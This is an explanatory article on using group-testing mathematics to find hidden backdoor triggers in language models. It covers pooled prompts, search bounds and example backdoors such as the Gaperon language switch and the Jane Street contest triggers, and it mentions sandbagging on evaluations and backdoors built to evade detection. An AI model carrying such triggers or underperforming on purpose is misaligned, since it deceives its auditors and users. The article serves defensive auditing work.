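# Group testing for finding hidden triggered behaviours in AI models

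## The search problem and the idea of a pooled test

Group testing is a branch of mathematics about finding a few positive items in a large collection by testing items in pools instead of one at a time. It began in 1943 as a proposal to reduce the laboratory work of screening United States army recruits for syphilis, and has since been used for purposes ranging from factory inspection to Covid-19 screening. People who audit AI models face a similar search problem. A language model, which takes in a text (the prompt) and produces a response, may have a *hidden behaviour* that appears only under a particular condition and not in ordinary use. The word, phrase or situation that sets off the behaviour is its *trigger*.

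Suppose an auditor has such a model and a list of 10,000 possible triggers, and suspects that a handful are real. The list might include odd phrases, dates, company names, or signs that the model is being tested. The auditor can test any entry by putting it in a prompt and checking the response, but each test takes time and money. Testing several entries at once may make the search much faster and cheaper.

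### Hidden behaviours and backdoors

The best-studied hidden behaviours are *backdoors*, which someone plants during training. The makers of Gaperon, a family of French-English language models, planted a harmless one for other researchers to practise on. The models normally continue an English text in English, but if it ends with a certain sequence of three Latin words, they continue in French. A different sequence switches them to German. The makers trained the models on 25,600 doctored texts for each language to produce this behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reproduces a few of these texts. In one, a sentence about software breaks off after "store and analyze large volumes", the Latin words follow, and the sentence resumes with "de données à une échelle massivement parallèle".

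Each doctored text appeared only once among the trillions of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) used in training, but the models still learned the switch. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that when the triggers were tried on 1,000 fresh documents, the language changed in 89.6% to 99.3% of cases, depending on model size and language. Such a percentage is a *firing rate*, the probability that a true trigger produces its behaviour in one query. Papers on backdoors usually call it the attack success rate.

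An inexact version of a trigger can still activate the hidden behaviour. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) shuffled the three Latin words of the French trigger in the middle-sized Gaperon model. Five of the six orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a full reversal, worked about 70% of the time. This helps an auditor whose list contains a close match but not the exact phrase.

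A trigger can also be a type of input rather than a particular phrase. The test models in *ContextBench* (2025) include one that reacts to a system log showing that it is under audit, and another that reacts to news headlines from 2023. Hidden behaviours can also arise without anyone planting them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes deliberate underperformance on evaluations and censorship of particular topics among behaviours of this kind, and notes that training can produce them unintentionally. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe "natural" trojans (another word for backdoors), which arise when a model learns a false shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass. Ordinary testing tends to miss all of these because the models behave normally under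 almost all conditions, which is the reason Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives for backdoors.

A public contest in 2026 gives some idea of how hard the search is. The trading firm Jane Street released a small warm-up model and three large ones, each with a planted backdoor, and invited people to find the triggers. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by an entrant named tushard, relays the official results. About 15 people found the warm-up trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model spell out the golden ratio in English words. Three people solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The trigger of the solved model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, written with the letter O and full stops. Few auditors would have put that on a list of possible triggers,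 so a search through such a list would probably have missed it.

### Why testing one candidate at a time is wasteful

The obvious procedure is to run the model on one guess at a time. If five of the 10,000 entries are real, an auditor who tries them all gets 9,995 ordinary responses. Almost all of these provide little information, because each entry had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real before the test, and an ordinary response only lowers that chance to zero.

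Information theory puts a number on the waste. If a yes-or-no test comes out positive with probability *q*, its result carries on average

h(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when both results are equally likely. At *q* = 1/2,000 the figure is about 0.006 bits, so the auditor pays for a whole query and gets less than a hundredth of what a query could yield. A better test would have a real chance of coming out either way, and the simplest way to build one is to put many entries into it.

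### Dorfman's proposal

Robert Dorfman had this idea while the US Public Health Service was testing every military draftee's blood for syphilis. One chemical analysis per man was expensive, and most of the analyses found nothing. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, suggested mixing blood serum from, say, five men and analysing the mixture. If the mixture shows no sign of syphilis, one analysis has cleared all five men. If it does, the laboratory tests each man separately, using blood left over from his original sample.

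The saving depends on how rare the disease is and how large the pools are. With prevalence *p* and pools of *m* men, the expected number of analyses per man is

1/*m* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

The 1/*m* is each man's share of the test on his pool, and the rest is the chance that his pool tests positive and he needs a retest. At a prevalence of 1%, the best pool size is 11, and the laboratory runs 20% as many tests as it would if it tested everyone individually. With the best pool size for each prevalence, that figure rises to 72% at 15% prevalence and 99% at 30%.

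According to Dorfman, pooling is worthwhile only if the defect is rare and observing a group is easier or cheaper than observing its members separately. An auditor's list easily meets the rarity condition. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) shows that Dorfman's scheme, with the best pool size, needs at most 2√(*nk*) tests to find *k* positive items among *n*. For five true triggers among 10,000 items, that is at most about 447 tests.

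The condition that one test can check a whole group is less certain. It held for syphilis because, as Dorfman noted in a footnote, the blood tests were "extremely sensitive" and reacted even to greatly diluted samples. A prompt containing 45 unrelated phrases is unusual, and a model may not react to a trigger among them as it would to the trigger alone. In a trigger search, *dilution* means a fall in the firing rate as more candidates share a pool.

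With that reservation, the translation from blood to prompts is direct:

| Syphilis screening | Trigger search | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A man up for screening | *Candidate*: a possible trigger on the auditor's list | *n* in all |
| An infected man | *True trigger*: a candidate that does set off a hidden behaviour | *k* in all |
| A mixture of several men's serum | *Pool*: a set of candidates that share a test | *m* in each |
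| One chemical analysis | *Test*: one query to the model, or one reading of its internal state, with a positive or negative score | *T* in all |

Mathematicians call the infected men "defective items", and the term applies equally to the true triggers. The central problem of the field is to minimise *T* for given *n* and *k*.

### The OR rule

Most of the theory depends on the assumption that a pool tests positive exactly when it contains at least one true trigger. This is called the *OR rule*, after the logical "A or B", which is true if either part is true or both are. In symbols, let *K* be the set of true triggers, and let *y* be 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one. Then *y* = 1 exactly when the pool and *K* have at least one member in common.

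Under this rule, a pool tests positive whenever it contains a true trigger and never otherwise, so there are no *false alarms* or missed triggers. A positive result does not show how many true triggers the pool contains, since a pool with three gives the same result as a pool with one. Aldridge and colleagues treat the rule as an idealisation even for blood tests, and experiments are needed to find out how closely language models follow it.

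### Eight candidates, three tests

For example, suppose there are eight candidates and exactly one is a true trigger. It is number 6, but the auditor does not know this.

1. The auditor puts candidates 1, 2, 3 and 4 into one prompt. The response is ordinary, so the trigger must be 5, 6, 7 or 8.
2. The next prompt holds 5 and 6. The hidden behaviour appears, so the trigger is one of these two.
3. The last prompt holds 5 alone. The response is ordinary, which leaves 6.

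The auditor has identified candidate 6 without testing it by itself. Testing the candidates one at a time would take up to seven tests, and about 4.4 on average. Two tests would not always be enough to identify one candidate out of eight, because two yes-or-no results have only four possible combinations. Three results have eight, one for each candidate.

This was an *adaptive search*, since the auditor chose each pool after seeing the earlier results. In a *fixed design*, also called nonadaptive, the auditor chooses all the pools beforehand and can send every query at once. Three tests are again enough, with the pools {5, 6, 7, 8}, {3, 4, 7, 8} and {2, 4, 6, 8}. No two candidates belong to the same combination of pools, so the pattern of results identifies a single candidate. For example, positive, negative, positive identifies candidate 6, which is in the first and third pools but not the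 second.

Both methods assume that there is only one trigger. If candidates 3 and 6 are both triggers, the fixed design gives three positive results. This is the pattern for candidate 8, so the auditor wrongly identifies 8 as the trigger. Halving correctly finds candidate 3 but misses 6, because it never tests candidates 5 to 8.

### Whether, one, or all

The number of tests an auditor needs therefore depends on what the auditor wants to know. Under the OR rule, an auditor can learn *whether* the list contains any true trigger with a single test that pools all *n* candidates. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, started from a similar question. Its initial goal, according to Reese and colleagues, was to tell whether somebody had trojaned a given model, though its teams had no list of candidates. If an auditor does have a list, a negative result rules out the candidates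 on it but not other triggers.

The halving procedure, known as binary splitting, finds *one* true trigger. After a positive test of the whole list, it needs at most log₂ *n* further tests, rounded up, so eight candidates take four tests in all. Finding one trigger may be enough for a company deciding whether to use a model from an outside supplier, because one proven backdoor is reason to reject the model.

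Finding all of the triggers takes more tests. The auditor removes each trigger once it is found and searches the remaining candidates again, until a pool of everything left tests negative. For *k* triggers among *n* candidates, this takes roughly *k* log₂ *n* tests, or fewer than 80 for five triggers among 10,000, and the auditor does not need to know *k* in advance. Anyone who wants to repair a model rather than reject it needs this full list. *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), a contest, set a large-scale task of this kind by giving entrants one language model containing thousands of trojans and asking them for the triggers.

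On a short list, the full search may save no tests. Suppose 3 and 6 are the true triggers among eight candidates. The auditor tests the whole list once and needs three more tests to find candidate 3. Those tests also rule out candidates 1 and 2, so the next pool is {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}, which tests positive. Then {4, 5} tests negative, {6} tests positive, and {7, 8} tests negative. The total is eight tests, the same as testing each candidate alone. Pooling saves tests when true triggers are rare, but here a quarter of the candidates were triggers.

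### What a test consists of

Each test involves some computing and then a judgement. The computing is measured in *forward passes*. A forward pass is one run of the network over a text, and it produces a score for every possible next token. A model writes its response one token at a time, so a response of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes. During each pass, the network also produces *activations*, the intermediate numbers that make up its internal state. The Gaperon model that Kulumba and colleagues studied has 32 layers and passes 4,096 of these numbers per token from one layer to the next. Reading the activations takes a single pass, and the model doesn't have to write a response.

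An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input, and is often just one direction in the space of activations. Researchers train it on labelled examples to detect some property of the text or of what the model is about to do, and it detects only that property. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English and applied them to texts with the Latin trigger. Through most of the middle and later layers, the probes classified the text as English. The signal that would produce French was already present in those layers, because when the researchers disrupted it at any of them, the model did not switch to French. The probes classified the text as French only at the last layer. An auditor who relied on such a probe at a middle layer would have scored a true trigger as negative.

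When the test is a query, a *grader* (a person, a program or another model) has to decide whether the response shows a hidden behaviour. A sudden switch to French is easy to grade, which is one reason Kulumba and colleagues chose it over harmful output. Grading is much harder when nobody knows what the behaviour will look like. In the Jane Street contest, tushard found that adding the line "Current year: 2025." to the first large model's standing instructions made it write a login check that compared passwords in plain text instead of scrambled ones. The effect was repeatable, and removing the colon or moving the line into the user's message made it disappear. It looked just like a backdoor, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted.

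Access also limits what an auditor can measure. *Black-box access* means seeing only inputs and outputs, which is enough for pooling candidates in a prompt. *White-box access* adds the activations and the weights, the numbers set by training. Pooled readings of activations need at least some white-box access, and the weights can sometimes lead to a trigger without any search through a list. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that an entrant spent about a month on prompts and activations without success. On the last day, the entrant compared the weights of the large models with those of the public model they were based on, and noticed tokens made of the letter O and full stops in the first large model, which led to the Game of Life. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) often ranks one of the trigger's own tokens first out of a vocabulary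 of 49,152, without running the suspect model. It needs a trusted copy of the original model, and an attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor that evades it.

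## How pools are chosen and how few tests are enough

The number of tests a pooled search needs is easiest to calculate in an ideal case, where every test obeys the OR rule without error and a pool can hold any number of candidates. Language models don't meet either condition exactly, so a real search needs at least as many tests as the ideal case. For the earlier list of *n* = 10,000 candidates with *k* = 5 true triggers, an auditor who tests them one by one needs 10,000 tests. Pooling can reduce that to between 60 and 450, depending on how many rounds of testing the auditor has time for and how certain the answer must be.

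### The counting bound

After *T* tests, all the auditor has to go on is a string of *T* results, each positive or negative. There are at most 2^*T* such strings. The number of possible answers is the number of ways to choose *k* triggers from *n* candidates, written C(*n*, *k*) and read "*n* choose *k*":

C(*n*, *k*) = *n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *k* + 1) / *k*!

If two different sets of triggers would produce the same string, the auditor cannot tell them apart. Every possible set therefore needs a string of its own, which means that 2^*T* must be at least C(*n*, *k*), or

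*T* ≥ log₂ C(*n*, *k*).

This is the *counting bound*, and it also applies to adaptive search. The earlier results determine the next pool, so two sets of triggers that have given the same results so far will also be tested with the same next pool. Sets of triggers can therefore still be distinguished only by their final strings of results.

In the running case there are about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of five. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 59.5, so no method can guarantee the right answer with fewer than 60 tests. This lower bound rises by only about *k* tests each time the list doubles in length. For five triggers among ten million candidates, it is 110 tests.

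Allowing an occasional wrong answer barely lowers this limit. Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013), in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing*, proved that if all sets are equally likely beforehand, the probability of naming the right one is at most 2^*T* / C(*n*, *k*). This is because *T* tests can produce at most 2^*T* different strings of results, and the auditor can name only one set for each string. The chance of success is at most 69% with 59 tests and at most 1 in 740 with 50.

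None of this shows that 60 tests are enough. An ideal yes-or-no question would halve the remaining possibilities every time, but testing a pool can only show whether it contains at least one true trigger.

### Halving, and Hwang's improvement

Repeated binary splitting works on a long list just as it did on eight candidates. Halving 10,000 candidates to 5,000, then 2,500, then 1,250 leaves a single one after at most 14 tests. Each round also opens with a test of everything still on the list, so finding each of the five triggers takes at most 15 tests. One last negative test shows that no triggers remain, which brings the maximum to 5 × 15 + 1 = 76 tests. *Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* (2021) gives the general limit for *k* triggers among *n* candidates as *k*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + *k* + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. An auditor who knows that there are exactly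 five triggers can skip the opening tests and the final one, and needs at most 70.

The waste occurs in the early tests of each round. A random half of the list misses all five triggers only about 1 time in 32, so the first halving test comes back positive 97% of the time. By the formula for h(*q*), such a test yields about 0.2 bits. Testing one candidate at a time yields little information for the opposite reason, because the result is nearly always negative.

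Frank Hwang's generalised binary splitting, published in 1972, avoids this by starting with smaller pools:

1. Choose a pool size that is a power of two and makes the two results about equally likely. For five triggers among 10,000 candidates the size is 1,024, and the pool tests positive about 42% of the time.
2. If the pool tests negative, clear all 1,024 candidates and draw a new pool from the rest.
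3. If it tests positive, halve it repeatedly. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, ten more tests find a true trigger.
4. Put the unresolved candidates back on the list, reduce *n* and *k* to match what is left, and choose the next pool size.

Finding each trigger now takes at most 11 tests. At most nine pools of 1,024 can come back negative before the list runs out, so the total is at most 55 + 9 = 64 tests. Baldassini and colleagues state the general guarantee as log₂ C(*n*, *k*) + *k*, which is 64.5 here. They also tuned the pool sizes further, which roughly halved the remaining gap to the counting bound.

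Hwang's method as described requires the auditor to know *k*. Aldridge and colleagues give a simpler version that needs only a rough estimate. The auditor divides the list into *k* parts, here five parts of 2,000, and runs ordinary binary splitting on each. Finding each trigger then takes at most 12 tests, and each part needs one negative test to confirm that no triggers remain, for a total of at most 65. If the estimate of five is wrong, the search still finds every trigger but takes somewhat more tests.

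Adaptive search is thus close to as cheap as any search can be, and further cleverness could save only a handful of tests.

### Searching in a few rounds

With halving, each pool depends on the previous result, so up to 76 queries must run one after another. If a response takes 20 seconds, that is about 25 minutes, which hardly matters for a single model. But if each test is an hour-long task for an AI agent, it is more than three days. An auditor who can run many queries in parallel would rather send them in a few large batches, or *stages*, even if that takes more queries in total.

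Dorfman's scheme has two stages. The first tests the *n* candidates in pools of *m*, which takes *n*/*m* tests. In the worst case, the *k* triggers fall into *k* different pools, and the second stage tests all *km* members of those pools individually. The sum *n*/*m* + *km* is smallest when *m* = √(*n*/*k*), which gives the total of 2√(*nk*). In the running case, that means 223 pools of up to 45 candidates and at most 225 retests, for a total of at most 448 tests. This is one more than the formula gives because the number of pools must be a whole number.

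C. H. Li extended the scheme to any number of stages in 1962. After each stage the auditor discards the negative pools, mixes the members of the positive ones together and divides them into smaller pools, until the last stage tests single candidates. With *s* stages, the best plan shrinks the pools by a factor of (*n*/*k*)^(1/*s*) each time. At most *k* pools are positive at any stage, so each stage takes about *k*(*n*/*k*)^(1/*s*) tests, and the whole search takes

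*s* · *k* · (*n*/*k*)^(1/*s*).

With three stages, for example, the auditor first tests 63 pools of about 159 candidates each. At most five pools test positive, which leaves at most about 795 candidates. The auditor then tests these in about 63 pools of 12 or 13, and in the last stage tests about 63 candidates individually.

| Stages | Tests for *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
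| 2 | 447 |
| 3 | 189 |
| 4 | 134 |
| 5 | 114 |
| 8 | 103 |

The second and third stages bring most of the saving. Beyond about ln(*n*/*k*) stages (between seven and eight here, where ln is the natural logarithm), the number of tests given by the formula starts to rise again. The formula assumes that each stage divides the candidates into new pools, with each candidate in exactly one pool. Putting candidates in several pools at once takes far fewer tests, even in a single stage.

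### Fixed designs and how to decode them

The usual notation for a fixed design is a *test matrix*, a table with a row for each test and a column for each candidate. An entry is 1 if the candidate is in the pool and 0 if not. Aldridge and colleagues use this example with seven candidates and five tests:

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
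| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | positive |

*Decoding* means working out the true triggers from such a table. The simplest method is COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit), which clears every candidate that appears in a negative test and reports the rest as triggers. Test A clears 1, 3 and 6, and test C clears 1 and 5, so COMP reports 2, 4 and 7.

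A second method, DD ("definite defectives"), starts from the same three remaining candidates and rechecks the positive tests. Test D contained 2, 3, 5 and 6, but 3, 5 and 6 are already cleared, so only candidate 2 can explain the result. In the same way, only candidate 4 can explain test E. DD reports 2 and 4 as triggers and treats everything else as ordinary. Candidate 7 is still uncertain, because its only test was B, which would have been positive without it. DD assumes 7 is ordinary because true triggers are rare, but an auditor can check with a sixth query containing 7 alone.

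COMP finds every true trigger but may also flag ordinary candidates, while DD flags only true triggers but may miss some. Both are quick even for very large matrices, and neither requires the value of *k* for decoding.

### Pools drawn at random

A good matrix for 10,000 candidates is surprisingly easy to make. The auditor puts each candidate into each pool at random with some probability *p*, independently of everything else. To find the best *p*, consider one ordinary candidate. A test clears it if the pool contains it and contains none of the *k* true triggers. The probability of this is

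*p*(1 − *p*)^*k*,

which is largest at *p* = 1/(*k* + 1), or about 1/*k* when *k* is large. The probability is then roughly 1/(e*k*), where e is about 2.718. After *T* tests, the expected number of ordinary candidates still under suspicion is about *n* · e^(−*T*/(e*k*)). It falls to one when

*T* = e · *k* · ln *n*.

In the running example this comes to 125 tests, which the auditor can send all at once. Each pool holds a sixth of the list, or about 1,667 candidates. That is far more than the 45 in Dorfman's pools and may be more than a prompt can usefully hold.

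COMP begins to work at 125 tests, but that number does not guarantee success. For exactly five triggers and *p* = 1/6, about 1.7 ordinary candidates are expected to survive 125 tests, so COMP will often flag an ordinary candidate as a trigger. Baldassini and colleagues quote a general result that (1 + δ) · e · *k* · ln *n* tests reduce the probability of any error to *n*^(−δ). That formula is slightly optimistic for *k* as small as five, so it is safer to calculate directly from *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*, which shows that the auditor needs 200 tests to keep the chance of a wrong flag below 1%.

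DD needs fewer tests because a few surviving ordinary candidates have little effect on its accuracy. It only requires that each true trigger appear in at least one test without any other trigger or survivor. If two ordinary candidates survive 125 tests, the chance that all five true triggers have such a test is still above 99%. For large lists with *k* below √*n*, DD begins to work at e · *k* · ln(*n*/*k*) tests, or about 103 here. *Group testing algorithms* (2013), which introduced DD, reports that it far outperformed COMP in simulations.

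Some of the remaining tests are needed because the random draw leaves some candidates in too few pools. The remedy is to put every candidate into the same number of pools, about 0.69 · *T*/*k*, and randomise only which pools those are. According to Aldridge and colleagues, this divides the test counts of both methods by about 1.31. COMP then needs about 96 tests and DD about 79, with each candidate in roughly 11 pools. DD's count is nearly as low as that of ordinary binary splitting, though binary splitting guarantees its answer.

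Choosing *p* requires a guess at *k*, but a wrong guess does only modest harm. Assuming twice as many triggers as there are raises the number of tests COMP needs by about 21%, from 125 to 152, while assuming half as many raises it by 36%, to 170. It is therefore better to guess high. A few preliminary tests can also provide an estimate of *k*. With *p* = 0.13, five triggers would make half of all pools positive, so a much higher share suggests a larger *k* and a much lower share suggests a smaller one.

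### What certainty costs in a single round

If an auditor wants a fixed design that works for every possible set of at most *k* triggers, the matrix must be *k*-disjunct. This means that for any candidate and any *k* others, at least one pool contains that candidate and none of those *k*. Each ordinary candidate then appears in at least one negative test, so COMP always gives the right answer.

One of the smallest non-trivial designs comes from geometry and uses nine tests to find up to two triggers among 12 candidates. The tests are arranged in a three-by-three grid, whose three rows, three columns and six diagonals (counting those that wrap round the edges) make 12 lines of three tests each. Each candidate has its own line and goes into the three tests on that line. Any two lines share at most one test, so two triggers can make at most two of another candidate's three tests positive. If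 that candidate is not a trigger, at least one of its tests comes back negative and rules it out.

The saving is necessarily small. If a candidate is in *k* or fewer pools and shares all of them, then up to *k* other candidates, one from each pool, could make all its tests positive, and the results would not show whether it is a trigger. So every candidate that does not have a pool to itself must be in at least *k* + 1 pools, and these sets of pools must barely overlap, which takes many tests. Paul Erdős, Péter Frankl and Zoltán Füredi conjectured in 1985 that any *k*-disjunct design with more candidates than tests needs at least (*k* + 1)² tests. In October 2026, Huang and Liu proved a lower bound of *k*² + *k* + 2 in *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*. The gap between this and the conjectured bound, as a fraction of the conjectured bound, shrinks to zero as *k* grows.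 Hu and Zhang (2026) then proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*. Their bound is exact whenever *k* + 1 is a power of a prime, as in the grid example, where (2 + 1)² = 9.

For five triggers the bound is 36. On a list of 10,000 that adds nothing, since the counting bound already demands 60. But the square matters in practice because the known designs for long lists need even more, on the order of *k*² log *n* tests. William Kautz and Richard Singleton found a way to build such designs from error-correcting codes in 1964. For the running case it works as follows:

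1. Number the candidates from 0 to 9,999 and write each number in base 23, which gives three digits *a*, *b* and *c*.
2. For each *x* from 0 to 10, calculate *a* + *bx* + *cx*² and take the remainder after division by 23.
3. Put the candidate into the pool labelled with that *x* and that remainder.

There are 11 × 23 = 253 pools, each with about 435 candidates. Two different candidates can share a pool for at most two values of *x*, because a quadratic equation has at most two solutions, even modulo a prime. Five triggers can therefore appear in at most 10 of an ordinary candidate's 11 pools, so at least one test clears it.

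So 253 tests are enough for certainty in one round. An adaptive search reaches the same certainty with 64 tests, and random pools come close to it with 200 or fewer.

### Accepting a small chance of error

The gap in the number of tests between designs that guarantee the right answer and designs that give it with high probability widens quickly as *k* grows. A guaranteed design has to work for every possible set of triggers, including sets that happen to line up awkwardly with the pools. If the auditor only needs the right answer with high probability, those sets matter much less, and the number of tests needed drops from order *k*² to order *k* log *n*. McMorrow and Scarlett (2025) note in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees* that the auditor can also reach the lower order by keeping the guarantee but allowing a small number of wrongly classified candidates.

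COMP and DD do not use all the information in the test results. A better decoder would find every set of five candidates that fits all the results. Checking all 8.3 × 10¹⁷ sets is impractical, and this kind of decoding is computationally hard in general. With only five triggers, however, COMP can first eliminate most of the candidates. After 108 tests with random pools, about six ordinary candidates remain along with the five triggers. That leaves only a few hundred sets of five to check, and the calculated chance that a wrong set also fits is under 1%. The better decoder therefore needs 108 tests to match the reliability that COMP reaches with 200.

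For very long lists, Aldridge and colleagues describe how the best fixed designs approach the counting bound itself, as long as *k* grows no faster than about *n*^0.409. For 10,000 candidates, that would be up to about 43 triggers. Above this level, fixed designs can no longer approach the bound because of *masking*. A true trigger is masked if each of its pools also contains another true trigger. All the results would be the same without it, so no decoder can be sure that it is there. When *k* is the square root of *n*, the best fixed design needs about 1.44 times as many tests as the counting bound, and the ratio increases for larger *k*.

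These results describe what happens as the list grows without bound, and a list of 10,000 is not very close to that. The efficient method that attains the limit on the number of tests divides the candidates into √(ln *n*) compartments, or three for *n* = 10,000, and decodes them in turn. Aldridge and colleagues know of no attempt to use the method in practice.

If the auditor draws random pools after the model is finished, the small chance of error is the same for every set of triggers, even one that an attacker chose. But an attacker who knows the pools beforehand could pick triggers that mask each other. Someone who audits many models should therefore draw new pools for each one or use a disjunct design.

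Under the OR rule, a second round can eliminate the error. The auditor first runs random pools, applies COMP, and then tests each remaining candidate alone. In the running case, the total is lowest with 94 tests in the first round, which leaves about 15 ordinary candidates along with the five triggers. The total then averages 114 tests. Dorfman's scheme also identifies the triggers without error in two rounds, but it can take nearly four times as many tests.

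| Method | Rounds | Tests for *n* = 10,000, *k* = 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 1 | 10,000 | certain |
| Dorfman | 2 | at most about 447 | certain |
| Disjunct design from codes | 1 | 253 | certain for up to five triggers |
| Random pools, COMP | 1 | 125 by formula, 200 for 99% reliability | may accuse ordinary candidates |
| Random pools, DD | 1 | 103 by formula | may miss triggers |
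| Random pools, check of all fitting sets | 1 | 108 | at least 99% reliable if *k* is known |
| Random pools, then survivors singly | 2 | 114 on average | certain |
| Repeated binary splitting | up to 76 | at most 76 | certain |
| Hwang | up to 64 | at most 64 | certain if *k* is known |
| Counting bound | any | 60 | no method can guarantee success with fewer |

More rounds would bring the methods that guarantee a correct answer closer to the bound. Peter Damaschke and Azam Sheikh Muhammad proved that four rounds are enough for the average number of tests to approach the bound on long lists.

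### When pooling stops paying

How rare true triggers must be for pooling to save tests depends on the kind of search.

As the number of triggers grows, a fixed design that must never fail is the first to lose its advantage over testing candidates one at a time. Hu and Zhang's bound implies that once (*k* + 1)² reaches *n*, such a design needs at least as many tests as there are candidates. On a list of 10,000, this happens at 99 triggers, just under 1% of the list. An adaptive search would find the same 99 triggers with certainty in fewer than 900 tests.

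Fixed designs that allow a small chance of error remain better than testing candidates individually up to a larger number of triggers. Bay, Price and Scarlett (2020), in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Probabilistic Group Testing in General Sparsity Regimes*, showed that the minimum number of tests is approximately the smaller of *n* and a constant times *k* log *n*. For 10,000 candidates, the two are equal at roughly 730 triggers, or 7% of the list. Beyond that point, an auditor who wants a single round may as well test every candidate alone. With 730 triggers, Hwang's method would still need only about 4,500 tests.

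When fewer than a third of the candidates are true triggers, adaptive pooling can always save at least some tests in the worst case. Riccio and Colbourn proved that on long lists it saves none in the worst case once *k* reaches 0.369*n*. Hu, Hwang and Wang conjectured that the turning point is exactly *n*/3, a conjecture that Aldridge and colleagues still listed as open in May 2026. There is little to gain near that level because the counting bound is already 92% of *n* when a third of the candidates are triggers.

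An auditor looking for a few planted phrases is far from these limits, unless the list contains many near-duplicates. Here *k* counts the entries that set off a hidden behaviour, and one backdoor can account for many of them. The Gaperon model, for instance, reacts to its three Latin words in any order, so a list with all six orders would contain six triggers for one behaviour. A list with hundreds of spellings and word orders of each phrase could push *k* into the hundreds. An auditor can use fewer tests by listing one version of each phrase first and trying the variants after a version tests positive.

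## Putting many candidate triggers into one prompt

No published experiment appears to have mixed a true trigger with many ordinary candidates in one prompt and measured how often the trigger still works. The evidence for pooled prompts is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments in which researchers planted several triggers in one model, moved single triggers around within a prompt, or gave models many unrelated questions at once. This evidence supports pools of ten or twenty candidates better than the pools of a thousand or more that would be best in theory.

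### Building a pool

The simplest pool is a list. The auditor puts each candidate on its own line and adds a plain request, such as "Suggest a recipe for lentil soup." The request gives the model something to respond to, and if it stays the same across pools, the auditor knows roughly what an ordinary response looks like. A list keeps every candidate intact and is easy to reshuffle, but few real prompts look like one, and the model may comment on the list instead of answering the request.

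Spreading the candidates through a document, one to a paragraph, looks more natural and is closer to the way many planted triggers appear in training. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. They cut ordinary web texts after 25 to 50 words, inserted a trigger of three unusual words and continued with the hidden behaviour. In these texts, as in Gaperon's, the behaviour starts right after the trigger. Only one candidate in a pool can come directly before the model's response, so if a backdoor depends on that position, the query tests only the last candidate.

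The candidates can also go into the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. This suits candidates that describe the model's situation, such as the date, its employer or the tools it can use. The "Current year: 2025." line in the Jane Street contest, for instance, worked only in the system prompt.

A trigger's position in the prompt can also affect whether it fires, though the evidence is mixed. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted three kinds of backdoor in two chat models to make them comply with harmful requests, then put the trigger at the start, in the middle or at the end of 50 test prompts. They conclude that position has minimal effect, and most of the differences are modest for so few prompts. But one backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat fired in 66% of prompts with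 the trigger at the start, 60% in the middle and 18% at the end. The same backdoor also fired least often at the end in the other model.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't know where in the prompt it works best, so it helps to shuffle the order of candidates from pool to pool. In a fixed design each candidate usually appears in several pools, so shuffling tests it in several positions without extra queries.

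### Candidates that cannot share a pool

Unlike odd phrases, descriptions of the world may contradict each other when they share a prompt, as "The year is 2024" and "The year is 2028" do. A backdoor that depends on the year being 2028 activates only if the model can infer that year from the prompt, and including both statements leaves the date unclear. The auditor therefore learns almost nothing about either candidate from a negative result. Conflicting statements about the user's employer or identity cause the same problem.

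Other conditions apply to the whole prompt, such as being entirely in Spanish or having no capital letters. These can share a pool only with candidates that leave the condition true. Length is especially awkward because, according to *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it can set off a backdoor by itself, so a long pool could test positive even if none of the candidates in it is a true trigger. A control prompt of the same length, filled with harmless strings, would reveal this.

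Contradictions add few tests if the auditor plans the pools around them. If the list includes 30 different years, each pool can hold at most one of them, so the auditor needs at least 30 pools, but each can also hold other candidates. By a theorem of András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, 10,000 candidates always fit into 500 pools of 20 with no contradictions inside a pool, provided that no candidate contradicts 500 or more of the others. Contradictions are harder to avoid with fewer, larger pools. If the auditor divides the list into five pools of 2,000, for example, six different years are enough to force two into the same pool.

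### Several triggers in one model

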